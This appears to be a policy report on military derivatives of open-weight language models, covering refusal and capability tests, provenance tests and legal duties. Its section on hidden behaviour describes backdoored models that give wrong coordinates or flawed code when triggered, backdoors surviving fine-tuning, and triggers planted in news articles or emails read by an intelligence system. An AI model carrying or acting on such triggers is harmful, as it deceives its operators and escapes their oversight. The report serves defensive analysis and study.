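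Even for an unmodified model, the finding is limited evidence of how it would respond to military requests. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the exploit tasks that looked like technical work. Military requests often look like ordinary work too. For example, an officer can ask for the weak points of a bridge, or a summary of who visits a certain building, without mentioning a strike.

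Attackers can also use a model through legitimate software. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker who breached several South Korean banks in September and October 2026 used an open-source security-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

A refusal test of the base model has some value for an army that runs that model unchanged, perhaps because it has no one who can retrain the model. The test can also be evidence that the developer took reasonable care, which may matter to a court. But it doesn't help predict what a derivative will refuse, because retraining can add refusals as well as remove them. For example, a ministry could take a base model that helps with anything and train it to reject requests that would break the law of armed conflict. Only tests of the derivative could show whether that training had worked.

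### A base model that lacks a capability

A finding that the base model can't do something holds up better, but how much better depends on why it can't.

Some models fail because of general weaknesses, such as losing track of long tasks, using tools badly or reasoning poorly, which a ministry can't fix cheaply with a specialised dataset. OpenAI's cybersecurity result is the best evidence for this. ChatBIT's base model was probably weak in the same way. If a serious effort by a strong laboratory fails to raise such a model's score, most armies would probably fail too.

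Other models fail because they lack particular knowledge. A base model trained on public text won't have learned the layout of an enemy air base or the signature of a new radar, but a ministry that has those records can train the model on them. Testing the base model therefore provides very little evidence of how the derivative would perform on tasks that require this knowledge.

Other models can do the task but fail to do it in the test. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice in 41 tries on ExploitBench, yet by Moonshot's count it solved a third of the tasks on another test that required the same outcome. The two tests differed in their software, hints and number of attempts. Someone who had seen only the ExploitBench result might have concluded that the model could not do this at all.

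Heavy training can quickly raise a model's capabilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3 and came out about three months after it. It solved 81% of Moonshot's tasks, compared with 33% for K3. Moonshot knows its own model better than any army does, and Maier says the company used substantially more reinforcement learning. Few ministries could repeat that, but one that hired a company like Moonshot could, so a base model's capability scores are no reassurance about a state with a leading laboratory.

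A tester could make such a finding more useful by fine-tuning at several budgets, say $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million, and reporting how the score changes. If the score stayed flat, that would suggest more money won't help much. If it rose with the budget, that would be a warning, even if every score were still low. A government would learn more from either result than from a single score, though neither would prove anything about secret data.

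These findings also go out of date, because a ministry can switch to a newer base model. In August 2025, every model that OpenAI tested scored zero on simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated network, though the networks were different and the results are only loosely comparable. But Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from 6–7 months earlier. A finding that today's open models lack some cyber ability may therefore hold for about half a year if closed models already have that ability.

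### A base model with no hidden behaviour

A model's developer, or someone who tampers with its training data, could make it behave normally until its input contains a particular word, date or topic, and then, for example, give wrong coordinates or write software with a deliberate flaw. Security researchers call this a backdoor.

Clean trials do little to rule out a backdoor, because the failures are concentrated in prompts that contain its trigger. Three hundred clean trials could put the average failure rate below 1% and still miss the backdoor. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible sequences, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years.

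Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments. Kurita and others showed in 2020 that someone can alter a model's weights so that a backdoor survives later fine-tuning. Hubinger and others found in 2024 that planted deceptive behaviour could persist through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training designed to expose it. In the same year, Cheng and others passed specially built backdoors from one model to another by distillation.

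A ministry can easily train away refusals, even though developers work hard to put them in, because it can see when the model refuses and train directly against that. A backdoor is harder to remove if the ministry doesn't know the trigger, because it never sees the behaviour it would need to correct.

In all of these experiments, researchers planted the behaviour on purpose. The results show that a derivative can inherit such behaviour, not that any widely used base model has a backdoor. Chang and colleagues also caution that not every trait survives every change. A derivative may keep a good deal of its parent's behaviour, but retraining can change a lot of it, and only tests of the derivative can show how much is left. The foreword to the House committees' report therefore overstates the case when it says that each product made from a Chinese model carries "the original model’s training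 and behavior".

Some differences in behaviour are easier to find, provided that testers use the right language. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. The censorship is not a backdoor in the usual sense, and Chinese rules may have required it. But a tester who worked only in English would have missed most of it. A ministry that plans to use a model in Arabic or Ukrainian should not rely on tests in English.

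If outsiders test the base model and find nothing wrong, they still don't know what the military has added to its own version. The military could plant its own triggers, for instance to make the model stop working if someone steals it. It could also introduce odd behaviour by accident, through errors in its training data.

The ministry also has reason to worry, because it has to trust weights that a foreign company made. This applies both to a PLA institute that used Llama and to a Western contractor that builds on Qwen. Running the model on a closed network stops it from sending data to its developer, but does not keep triggers out of the material it reads. An intelligence system like ChatBIT is meant to read public material from abroad, so a foreign government could put the trigger into a news report or journal article that the system is likely to process.

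CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would follow instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded, but an automated system that kept inventing new ones needed fewer rounds to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against the closed American models. Fine-tuning could make a derivative better or worse at resisting such attacks, so a ministry would have to repeat the test on its own version.

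A ministry can test for hidden triggers more thoroughly than any outsider, since it has the derivative, the training data and examples of real use, but it can't try every trigger. It can limit the damage from any it misses by having people check the model's answers, or by comparing them with those of a model from another country. The simplest precaution is to start from a domestic base model, which may be one more reason for Chinese military buyers to ask for DeepSeek and Qwen. Most countries don't have a domestic model of that quality and will have to decide how far they trust a foreign one.

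## Whether descent can be proved when the builder does not disclose it

Tests of Llama or Qwen help in judging a military model only if someone knows that the army built it on one of them. If the builder keeps that secret, an investigator has to look for traces of the parent in the suspect model. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on whether the investigator has the model's weights, can send it questions, or has only text that it wrote.

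Investigators can wrongly link two unrelated models (a false positive) or miss a real derivative. A proper statistical test controls the rate of false positives. It computes a p-value, the chance of seeing at least this much similarity if the two models were unrelated (the null hypothesis). Several provenance tests give no p-value, only a similarity score and a cut-off that worked on known cases.

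### With the suspect model's weights

Weights are the best evidence of descent. A derivative starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them, while models trained separately start from different random numbers and end far apart. In the earlier LoRA example, about 84% of the weights stay exactly as Meta published them, so an investigator who had that file could compare it with Llama number by number, without statistics. Statistics become useful after full fine-tuning, pruning or long retraining.

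Cisco offers a free tool called Model Provenance Kit that compares two models in stages:

1. Compare the configuration files, which list details such as the number of layers. If the architectures are identical, the kit can class the models as related without opening the weights. Unclear cases go on to the next steps.
2. Compare the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. The kit measures both their sizes and their positions relative to one another.
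3. Compare the normalisation layers, small sets of weights that rescale the numbers passing between larger matrices. Fine-tuning changes them little.
4. Compare how the overall size of the weights rises and falls from the first layer to the last.
5. Compare a sample of individual weights directly. For unrelated models, the correlation should be close to zero.
6. Combine the five weight measures into a score between 0 and 1, and treat 0.70 or more as a sign of common origin.

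The first step is too weak to support an accusation, because developers often copy one another's published designs. An accuser should rely only on the kit's weight score, which sensibly excludes the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), since unrelated developers often share one.

Cisco's score has no formal null hypothesis, so a score of 0.8 does not correspond to a particular probability of descent. Its error rates come from a benchmark of 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, including difficult cases such as independent copies of a popular design. The toolkit classified 107 of the 111 pairs correctly. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%, which imply that the toolkit missed three related pairs and wrongly identified one unrelated pair as related.

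Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. That could explain the three misses, but it is harder to see how it explains the false positive, since neither model in an unrelated pair was derived from the other.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, present a weight test that does have a null hypothesis, namely that the two models started from independent random weights. They take both models' embedding tables and compute the rotation that best lines up one with the other. If the models are unrelated, this rotation is random. If they are related, it is close to no rotation at all, or to a simple reordering of the columns. Let n be the number of columns and let c measure how close the rotation comes to the best-fitting reordering, with n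 as the maximum. Then p is at most about

n! × e^(−c²/2).

The factor n!, which is n × (n − 1) × … × 1, corrects for having picked the best of all possible reorderings.

Researchers tested this on a small Qwen model with 896 columns. They erased its embedding table, gave it a different tokeniser and trained it on 12 billion tokens, after which c was 325.9. The natural logarithm of 896! is about 5,199 and c²/2 is about 53,105, so p was around e^(−47,906), or 10^(−20,800). The test needs enough training to detect a link. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was only 94.5, and the test found no significant link because the formula doesn't drop below 1 until c reaches about 102.

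A p-value that small rules out coincidence, but it does not show which model came first. Zhang and Goldstein say that their method cannot yet determine how several related models descend from one another, and that some combinations of changes to the weights might go undetected. For a military model, release dates would usually show which came first, but it would be harder to tell whether an army started from Llama itself or from another Llama derivative such as Vicuna.

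### With questions only

If a suspect model answers questions but its weights are out of reach, an investigator can look for shared mistakes. Good models agree on many correct answers whether or not they are related, but they are less likely to make the same unusual errors by chance. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, turn this into a test, for which the investigator needs the suspected parent's weights:

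1. Give the parent 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a public test, rotating the options so that each one appears under every letter.
2. Keep the questions that the parent gets wrong in the same way in nearly every order, and by a clear margin.
3. Prefer mistakes that an unrelated model rarely makes, and choose the best 40 questions.
4. Put these to the suspect in all four orders, which takes 160 queries.
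5. Calculate the share of the 160 answers that match the parent's.

A version of Qwen-2.5-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen3 model did so on 10. With 40 questions picked at random, the gap was much smaller, with 32 matches for the fine-tuned version and 21 for the Qwen3 model.

The null hypothesis is again that the models are unrelated. This test does not give a p-value either, because unrelated models trained on similar text share some mistakes, and nobody knows exactly how many to expect. The Oxford researchers measured its performance on 770 pairs of models. With the cut-off set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs, the test identified 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%). The 770 pairs came from only 56 models in seven families, so they amount to far fewer than 770 independent trials. The test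 also assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model to defeat it. Its developers warn against using it as "the sole basis for attribution or enforcement decisions".

Error rates like these do not transfer well between settings. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reported high detection rates and almost no false positives for its own query test on about 700 derivatives. On the Stemma benchmark, the same test found only 7.1% of related pairs. Much of the difficulty came from formatting, because many suspect models received their questions in a chat template and the parent models did not. When every model received plain text, the best rival's detection rate rose from 19.4% to 81.6%. An investigator who managed to query a military system probably wouldn't know what template or hidden instructions surrounded each question.

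Query tests identify a model's family more reliably than its exact parent. *TokenPrint* (2026) tested five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, comparing each with 33 candidates, and reports that the true base model ranked first once and second four times. After heavy retraining, these tests can even point to the wrong family. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that an NVIDIA model with a documented Llama base answered more like Qwen than like any Llama.

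The company Writer markets a model called Palmyra X5 as its own and has not named a base model. The same paper measured a difference of 0.141 between its answers and those of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, on a scale where two samples from a single model typically differ by 0.140. *Forty Questions* (2026), using a different set of questions, also found that each of the two models was the other's closest match, but cautions that this does not prove derivation. Writer's service also billed 243 input tokens for a one-line question, so it may add text that affects the answers. Palmyra X5 seems quite likely to be built on Qwen, but someone with access to the weights could find out in minutes.

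Another flaw of searching for the closest match is that it always returns a candidate, even if the true parent is not on the list. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can return none. It starts from the null hypothesis that all candidates are equally similar to the suspect model. If the closest candidate is more similar than chance would explain, the method sets it aside as a possible ancestor and tests the rest again, stopping when no candidate stands out. In trials with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, it found both 96% of the time and named 2.1 models on average. None of the models had more than 3 billion parameters, and the method's guarantee does not cover a parent left off the list.

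### With text only

Sometimes an investigator has only documents that a model may have written. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether such documents came from a derivative of a known model. The test relies on the fact that language models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training.

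1. Take the parent's training data in the order in which the developer used it, and record which batch contains each sequence of eight tokens.
2. Count how many of the suspect text's eight-token sequences occur in each batch.
3. Compute the rank correlation between those counts and the order of the batches. It is 1 if later batches always have more matches and about 0 if order makes no difference.

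The null hypothesis is that the text is independent of the parent's training run. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so unrelated text, whatever its subject, should not systematically match later batches better than earlier ones. The test therefore gives a valid p-value. An investigator who accepts only p-values below 0.01 will wrongly link unrelated text to the parent about 1% of the time, and that error rate does not depend on any benchmark.

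The drawback is that the test needs a lot of text. The table gives median p-values for text from Pythia, a research model with 6.9 billion parameters, both when its training reached the end of the indexed data and after more training.

| Tokens of text | No further training | 10% more training | 43% more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 0.025 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 6.4 million | 0.002 | 0.093 | 0.42 |
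| 19.2 million | 0.0003 | 0.044 | 0.29 |

A military fine-tune adds far less than 10%, so the first column is the best guide. Even in that column, the evidence is only moderate at 1.28 million tokens, which is roughly a million words, or about 2,000 intelligence summaries of 500 words each. Summaries of troop movements may also share fewer phrases with the training data than the general text in this experiment did.

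A second version needs much less text. The developer returns to a late checkpoint, repeats the last part of training several times with the data reshuffled, and checks whether the original model gives the suspect text an unusually high probability compared with the copies. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of about 0.001, but a quarter of trials gave 0.06 or worse. In experiments with tiny models, the test lost its power once the suspect's builder had fine-tuned on a number of documents equal to 1% of the original training data. By the earlier estimate, ChatBIT's fine-tuning data came to about 0.005%.

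If investigators can also query the suspect model, they can measure the probability it assigns to each training passage and correlate those probabilities with the order of the passages in training. Kuditipudi and colleagues did this for more than 40 derivatives and got p-values of 10^(−8) or less for all but six. They also found strong evidence (p = 10^(−60)) that one widely used Pythia model had been trained on a different dataset from the one in its documentation, so the method can also detect unintentional documentation errors.

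All these versions of the test need the parent's training data in the order it was used. Pythia's developers publish this, but most developers of open-weight models do not. Meta could presumably run the test on a suspected descendant of Llama, but a foreign government would need Alibaba's help to test a suspected descendant of Qwen. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a reluctant developer could disclose the order of just one part of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

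### NVIDIA's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen

NVIDIA's Nemotron family is a useful check on these methods because NVIDIA documents which of the models it built on Qwen's weights, which on Llama's and which on its own. In August 2026, Chang and colleagues, from Cisco and the model-fingerprinting company VAIL, tested whether two kinds of fingerprint matched that documentation.

Cisco's catalogue had 184 models, which were compared using the weight score from its kit. VAIL's had 1,159, which were compared by how their output probabilities responded to fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, the researchers took the closest neighbours in the catalogue (15 for Cisco, 100 for VAIL) and calculated what share were Qwen models. The enrichment is that share divided by Qwen's share of the whole catalogue, so a value of 1 means that Qwen models are as common among the neighbours as in the catalogue overall.

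| Nemotron models | Qwen share, Cisco | Enrichment | Qwen share, VAIL | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Qwen | 20.9% of neighbours (22 models) | 1.74 | 28.1% (27 models) | 1.89 |
| Built on NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% (9 models) | 0.99 | 20.4% (10 models) | 1.37 |
| Built on Llama | 0% (6 models) | 0 | 3.9% (9 models) | 0.26 |
| All Nemotron | 15.3% (37 models) | 1.27 | 21.7% (46 models) | 1.46 |

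Both methods put the groups in the expected order. To see whether chance could do the same, Chang and colleagues shuffled the group labels 100,000 times. The null hypothesis was that a model's group has nothing to do with its share of Qwen neighbours. If r shuffles produce an ordering at least as strong as the real one, then

p = (r + 1) / 100,001.

No shuffle matched the real result for Cisco, and only one did for VAIL, giving p-values of 0.00001 and 0.00002. These p-values are probably somewhat too low, because the test treats Nemotron models as independent when many are variants of one another. Cisco's result for the family as a whole is weak, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.56, which includes 1, the value for no enrichment.

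The result holds on average, but individual models overlap a lot. On Cisco's measure, an enrichment of 1.74 means about three Qwen models among 15 neighbours, when chance would give about two. On VAIL's measure, Qwen models made up 0 to 54% of the 100 closest neighbours for models NVIDIA built on Qwen, and 1 to 38% for those it built on its own weights. A single model's share therefore does not reliably show which group it belongs to.

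NVIDIA has used Qwen models to write training data, which might explain the middle row, where models with no Qwen weights still behave somewhat like Qwen on VAIL's measure but look unremarkable on Cisco's. Chang and colleagues mention this possibility but say they cannot separate it from differences between the two catalogues. They describe their findings as consistent with the documented lineage, "not an independent reconstruction of causal training history". They also knew the lineage in advance from NVIDIA's documents, and an investigator of a secret model would have no such documents.

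### What the evidence would support between states

Cisco's benchmark had one false positive among 56 unrelated pairs, a rate of 1.8%. With so few pairs, the true rate could be as high as about 8% at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, Cisco would need about 3,000 unrelated pairs with no false positives.

Suppose a government obtains a model and, before testing it, thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it descends from Llama. If the kit then classes the two as related, the probability of descent rises to about 85% if the false positive rate is 1.8%, but only to about 56% if the rate is 8%. Either figure would justify asking questions, but not publicly accusing another state. Searching a whole database increases the risk of a false match. At the 1.8% rate, comparing the model with 150 unrelated base models would produce two or three false matches, though the real number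 might be lower because Cisco chose hard pairs for its benchmark.

This calculation understates the evidence from an obvious match. It treats every score above 0.70 alike, but related pairs in the benchmark mostly scored near 1. If millions of weights are identical or nearly so, the benchmark's small size hardly matters, because no known process produces such a match by chance. A government with the weights should therefore treat the score as a reason to compare them directly, and publish that comparison so that others can repeat it.

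Even a perfect match shows only that two files are related. Anyone could fine-tune Llama on military documents and claim to have stolen the result from the PLA, so an accuser would also have to show where the file came from. That takes ordinary intelligence work, and the evidence may be hard to make public without exposing a source.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built it by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, that is, by using the smaller model's weights as the starting point for a larger one. Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch.

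The group's evidence is in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which measures how widely the weights in each attention matrix are spread, layer by layer. This gives a curve for each of the four types of attention matrix. Pangu's curves had an average correlation of 0.927 with Qwen's. Most other pairs among 12 models fell between 0.3 and 0.7, although some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. The curves also stayed similar in known cases of derivation, including a Qwen model that Alibaba itself had upcycled.

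That is suggestive, but a curve has only one point per layer, so each correlation is calculated from a few dozen numbers. Smooth curves often correlate strongly even when they are unrelated. Yoon and colleagues write that the curves reflect a model's architecture as well as its training, so two similar designs might produce similar curves. Twelve models are too few to show how often unrelated models reach a correlation of 0.93.

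Zhang and Goldstein report that the method later found 99.2% of related pairs in a larger benchmark, at a 1% false positive rate. But they note that the benchmark has no models enlarged from smaller ones, the kind HonestAGI accused Huawei of making. They list Pangu among models of "unclear origin".

HonestAGI's other evidence was a line in Huawei's code crediting the copyright to "The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (zhangxinyue, 2025). This shows that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which is legal under an open-source licence, but not that it reused Alibaba's weights.

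Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first of its kind built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that Huawei admitted using other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. The accuser, who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, was effectively anonymous, and The Decoder reports that the analysis disappeared from GitHub.

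The dispute therefore ended without a finding either way. HonestAGI's evidence justified asking Huawei for its training records but did not prove copying.

### South Korea's model contest

In the South Korean case, the accused company opened its records. The government was funding five teams to build independent national models and planned to eliminate one of them in January 2026. On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's entry, Solar Open 100B, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. According to KoreaTechDesk, his main evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' normalisation layers.

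Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 if they do and 0 if they have nothing in common. The trouble is that the weights in a normalisation layer are typically all positive and cluster around a common value, so any two such lists point in much the same direction. If two unrelated lists have the same mean and their entries typically vary from it by 18%, their cosine similarity is about

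1 / (1 + 0.18²) ≈ 0.97,

which is almost exactly what Ko found. The same layers supply one of the five measures in Cisco's kit. Fine-tuning barely changes them, so a derivative's will match its parent's, but this alone doesn't mean that an unrelated model's will differ. The kit is safer because it uses four other measures as well.

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, made this point at a briefing on 2 January for about 70 people from industry and government. Digital Today reports that he also showed the model's training logs and checkpoints. The logs and checkpoints were the best evidence because they let others follow the model's development from the beginning.

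His other arguments were weaker. He said the layers in question made up only 0.0004% of the model, but that is still about 400,000 numbers, and their small share would have been no defence if they had been exact copies. He also said that Solar shared only 41% of its vocabulary with GLM. The same 80,000 tokens are 53% of GLM's smaller vocabulary, and a builder can replace the vocabulary and keep the weights anyway.

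Ko deleted his report. According to Asia Business Daily, he wrote in a later post that similar structure and training code would naturally make the two models' embeddings look alike. He still maintained that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without disclosing it. Kim called that technically impossible because Zhipu had never published the code. Upstage corrected a licence notice for some of its published code for running the model.

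Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the science minister thanked both men and that a presidential adviser praised a "clean resolution" within two days. VentureSquare's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* describes industry calls for a proper verification system. The contest continued, and by September it had eliminated a team whose open model Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) considered the best from outside China in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*.

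Upstage disproved the accusation against it in two days because it had public weights, good records and a strong reason to show them. A defence ministry accused of using Llama might have equally good records, but it would have little reason to open them and could simply deny the accusation, as Huawei did.

### What counts as descent

An accuser also has to define what makes one model a descendant of another. Cisco has published a definition, which it calls a constitution. It treats two models as related if a causal chain of weight derivation connects them. The chain can include training from another model's weights, distillation, a mechanical change such as merging or compression, or exact copying, in any combination. A shared architecture, tokeniser or training objective does not count. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 are unrelated under this definition because Meta trained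 them separately.

A narrow definition is sensible because under a broad one, a licence or ban on one model could cover every model with a similar design. But experts disagree even about weights. Zhang and Goldstein treat two models as related if their training began from the same random numbers, while Cisco says a shared seed does not link them. Two models could therefore match on Zhang and Goldstein's test but be unrelated under Cisco's definition, though this should rarely happen with an army's model and a foreign company's.

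Distillation is a much bigger problem. Cisco counts it even if the two models share no weights. Chang and colleagues count only "formal" distillation, and at present they exclude training on synthetic data alone. One way to draw the line is by what the builder had access to. In classic distillation, the student model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher model gives to each possible next token. Training on a chatbot's written answers is closer to using synthetic data. But many researchers call both practices distillation, and Cisco acknowledges that synthetic data blurs the boundary.

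The PLA work that used only American models' outputs is mostly excluded. The classifier trained on text from Claude appears to involve only synthetic data, and the same is probably true of the Xidian team's use of InstructGPT's answers.

The code summariser built by You and colleagues is harder to classify. They described their method as distillation, but they seem to have worked from GPT-3.5's written summaries. Cisco treats models as unrelated in doubtful cases, so this one would probably not count as a descendant of GPT-3.5. A test of its weights could at most point to the open-source model they trained, and would not show that GPT-3.5 was involved.

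This seems the right result for a rule about copied weights, but a poor one for a government that mainly worries about the PLA acquiring the abilities of American models. That government would need a separate rule about outputs, and evidence such as account records from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Cisco would rather miss a relationship between two models than allege a false one. It reasons that a false accusation does immediate harm, while manual reviews and licence audits can catch a missed case later. This reasoning works for companies, but no outsider will audit a classified military model, so a missed case would probably remain undetected.

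Cisco also accepts only three kinds of proof: documents from the organisation that released the model, verification of the weights themselves, and authoritative outside analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. A similarity score is not enough. The third kind is a little loose, because HonestAGI's disputed paper is already cited in several later ones. The first kind fits ChatBIT well, because its builders named Llama in their own paper. All the best-established military derivatives so far, including EdgeRunner 20B and Defense Llama, are known because someone on the builder's side named the base model, not because anyone detected it.

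### Access to a military model

Investigators normally cannot run any of these tests on a model on an isolated military network. Some of its text might become public, for instance if an army published propaganda the model had written. But investigators would need a great deal of text known to come from one model, as well as the parent's training records.

A leak would make the strongest tests of descent possible, because they need only one copy of the weights. If only a LoRA add-on leaked, investigators would have no base weights to compare, but they could attach it to each candidate base of the right size and see which combination worked best.

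An enemy is far more likely to recover a laptop or drone from the field than a server from a headquarters, and if the device's storage is not encrypted, the enemy also gets the weights of any model on it. EdgeRunner 20B is meant to run on a soldier's laptop, and Chinese researchers have worked on models small enough for drones. An army is probably least likely to lose the models it uses for its most sensitive planning.

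Inspection would need consent, but the test would be easy to run. Cisco's kit runs on an ordinary processor, and Zhang and Goldstein's method can work from a single pair of matrices. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the embedding table holds about 164 million numbers, or 1.3% of the model. An army could let inspectors compare that table on a computer inside the base without showing them the rest of the weights or any classified training data. The inspectors would still need a way to confirm that the table came from the model the army uses.

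## Whether any duty can reach a foreign military

Even if inspectors matched a PLA model to Llama, the match would have legal consequences only if the PLA owed someone a duty. Licences, export controls and the EU's AI Act can all create duties that still apply after a model is modified. None of them reaches a foreign army that has downloaded published weights, mostly for reasons other than the difficulty of proving descent.

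### Suing a state over a licence

Even if Meta could show that a PLA institute had accepted the Llama 2 licence and broken it, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 bars American courts from hearing a case against a foreign state, including its armed forces, unless an exception applies. Two exceptions might help Meta.

Waiver is one exception to a foreign state's immunity under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act. The Llama 2 licence selects California's law and courts, and the congressional report on the Act gave a state's agreement to another country's law as an example of an implied waiver. A Chinese military institute that clicked "I Accept" may therefore have given up its immunity. But courts read implied waivers narrowly, and a researcher who downloads a file probably has no authority to waive immunity on behalf of China.

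The other exception covers commercial activity. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that an act's nature, not its purpose, decides whether it is commercial, so a contract to buy army boots counts. Accepting a software licence seems commercial by that test. Meta would still need a link to the United States, such as a direct effect there. Its real complaint would concern what the institute later did with the model in China.

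Winning a lawsuit might not help Meta much either. The Act separately protects property under a military authority's control from seizure, and damages for misusing a free model would be hard to calculate. A court could order the PLA to delete its copy, but nobody could check that it had. Meta would do better to sue a state-owned arms company with commercial property in the United States.

A Chinese developer would have much the same trouble with a foreign army. Chinese courts have been able to hear commercial claims against foreign states since January 2024, so DeepSeek could in principle sue a foreign defence ministry in a Chinese court for breaking its older licence. But Chinese law shields foreign states' military property from seizure.

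### American export law

Export controls look more promising because a government enforces them and some depend on who will use an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* requires a licence to send certain listed items to China if the exporter knows they are meant for a military use or user. The bureau's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* covers any item, listed or not, that the exporter knows is meant for a military-intelligence use in China, Russia or several other countries.

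ChatBIT seems to be the kind of case the second rule was written for, but both rules apply only to items "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, and published weights generally are not. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology and software fall outside the regulations once they are available to the public "without restrictions upon" further dissemination. Llama's licence requires anyone who passes the model on to include its terms, but this probably doesn't count as such a restriction, because the terms don't limit who may receive a copy.

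The first Llama is a harder case because Meta initially gave it only to approved applicants, so it was not yet published in this sense. If one of the universities behind ChatBIT got its copy that way, the transfer was an export that the regulations covered. Meta would have needed a licence under the intelligence rule only if it knew of an intelligence use, and nothing suggests that it did. It is also unclear whether a research academy counts as a military-intelligence user. In any case, the duty would have fallen mainly on Meta as the exporter.

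Two American rules can control foreign goods that are made from or contain American items, which is close to what a duty based on descent would require. The foreign-direct-product rule controls some goods made abroad directly from American technology or software. The minimum-content rule, § 734.4 in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), controls foreign goods when controlled American content makes up more than a set share of their value, usually 25%.

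Suppose a contractor in a third country builds a $1 million intelligence system around a closed American model that needs an export licence. If the model accounts for $300,000 of the value, the export-controlled share is 30%, and the contractor needs to check whether American law allows a sale to the PLA. If the contractor uses Llama instead, the controlled share is zero, however much of the system's value comes from Llama. The foreign-direct-product rule doesn't cover the Llama system either, because that rule also applies only when the underlying technology is covered by the regulations.

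The exclusion for published files is a policy choice, and BIS has made exceptions to it. Ready-to-use files for 3D-printing guns remain subject to export controls even after someone posts them online. BIS could write a similar exception for model weights above some level of danger. Developers would have to check who was downloading their models, which Just Security argues would destroy the core of open access while doing little about foreign risks. Such an exception would also not cover the Chinese models that PLA buyers now ask for.

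In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is people. A separate American rule restricts what US citizens and companies may do for foreign military intelligence, even with items outside the regulations, so an American engineer would need a licence to help a Chinese military intelligence unit fine-tune Llama.

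A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that give "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule could slow a Chinese company training a new base model in Malaysia, but it would not hinder a fine-tune that costs a few dollars.

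In the law review note *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) finds that existing American controls on AI software cover only niche, closed-weight systems, and argues that many broader controls would be ineffective. That seems right for military derivatives of open models.

### The EU's military exclusion

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "with or without modification" exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The wording on modification comes close to addressing derivatives directly, since a ministry that fine-tunes a regulated civilian model for purely military use takes the result outside the Act.

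The exclusion reflects the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, but it has limits. An army's supplier must comply with the Act if the system later goes into civilian use. The exclusion is also written for AI systems, so the developer of a general-purpose base model keeps its own duties for the version it publishes in Europe. These limits do not bring the PLA under the Act, because the PLA does not offer its models on the European market.

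The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, likewise leaves out national defence.

### A duty that does follow descent

In the uranium trade, governments have already imposed duties that extend to material derived from what was sold. Australia sells uranium only to countries that have signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with it. The Australian foreign ministry's (DFAT) *Glossary* defines the covered material as Australian uranium "and nuclear material derived therefrom". Buyers may use it only for peaceful purposes, and they need Australia's consent before they pass it to another country or extract plutonium from the spent fuel.

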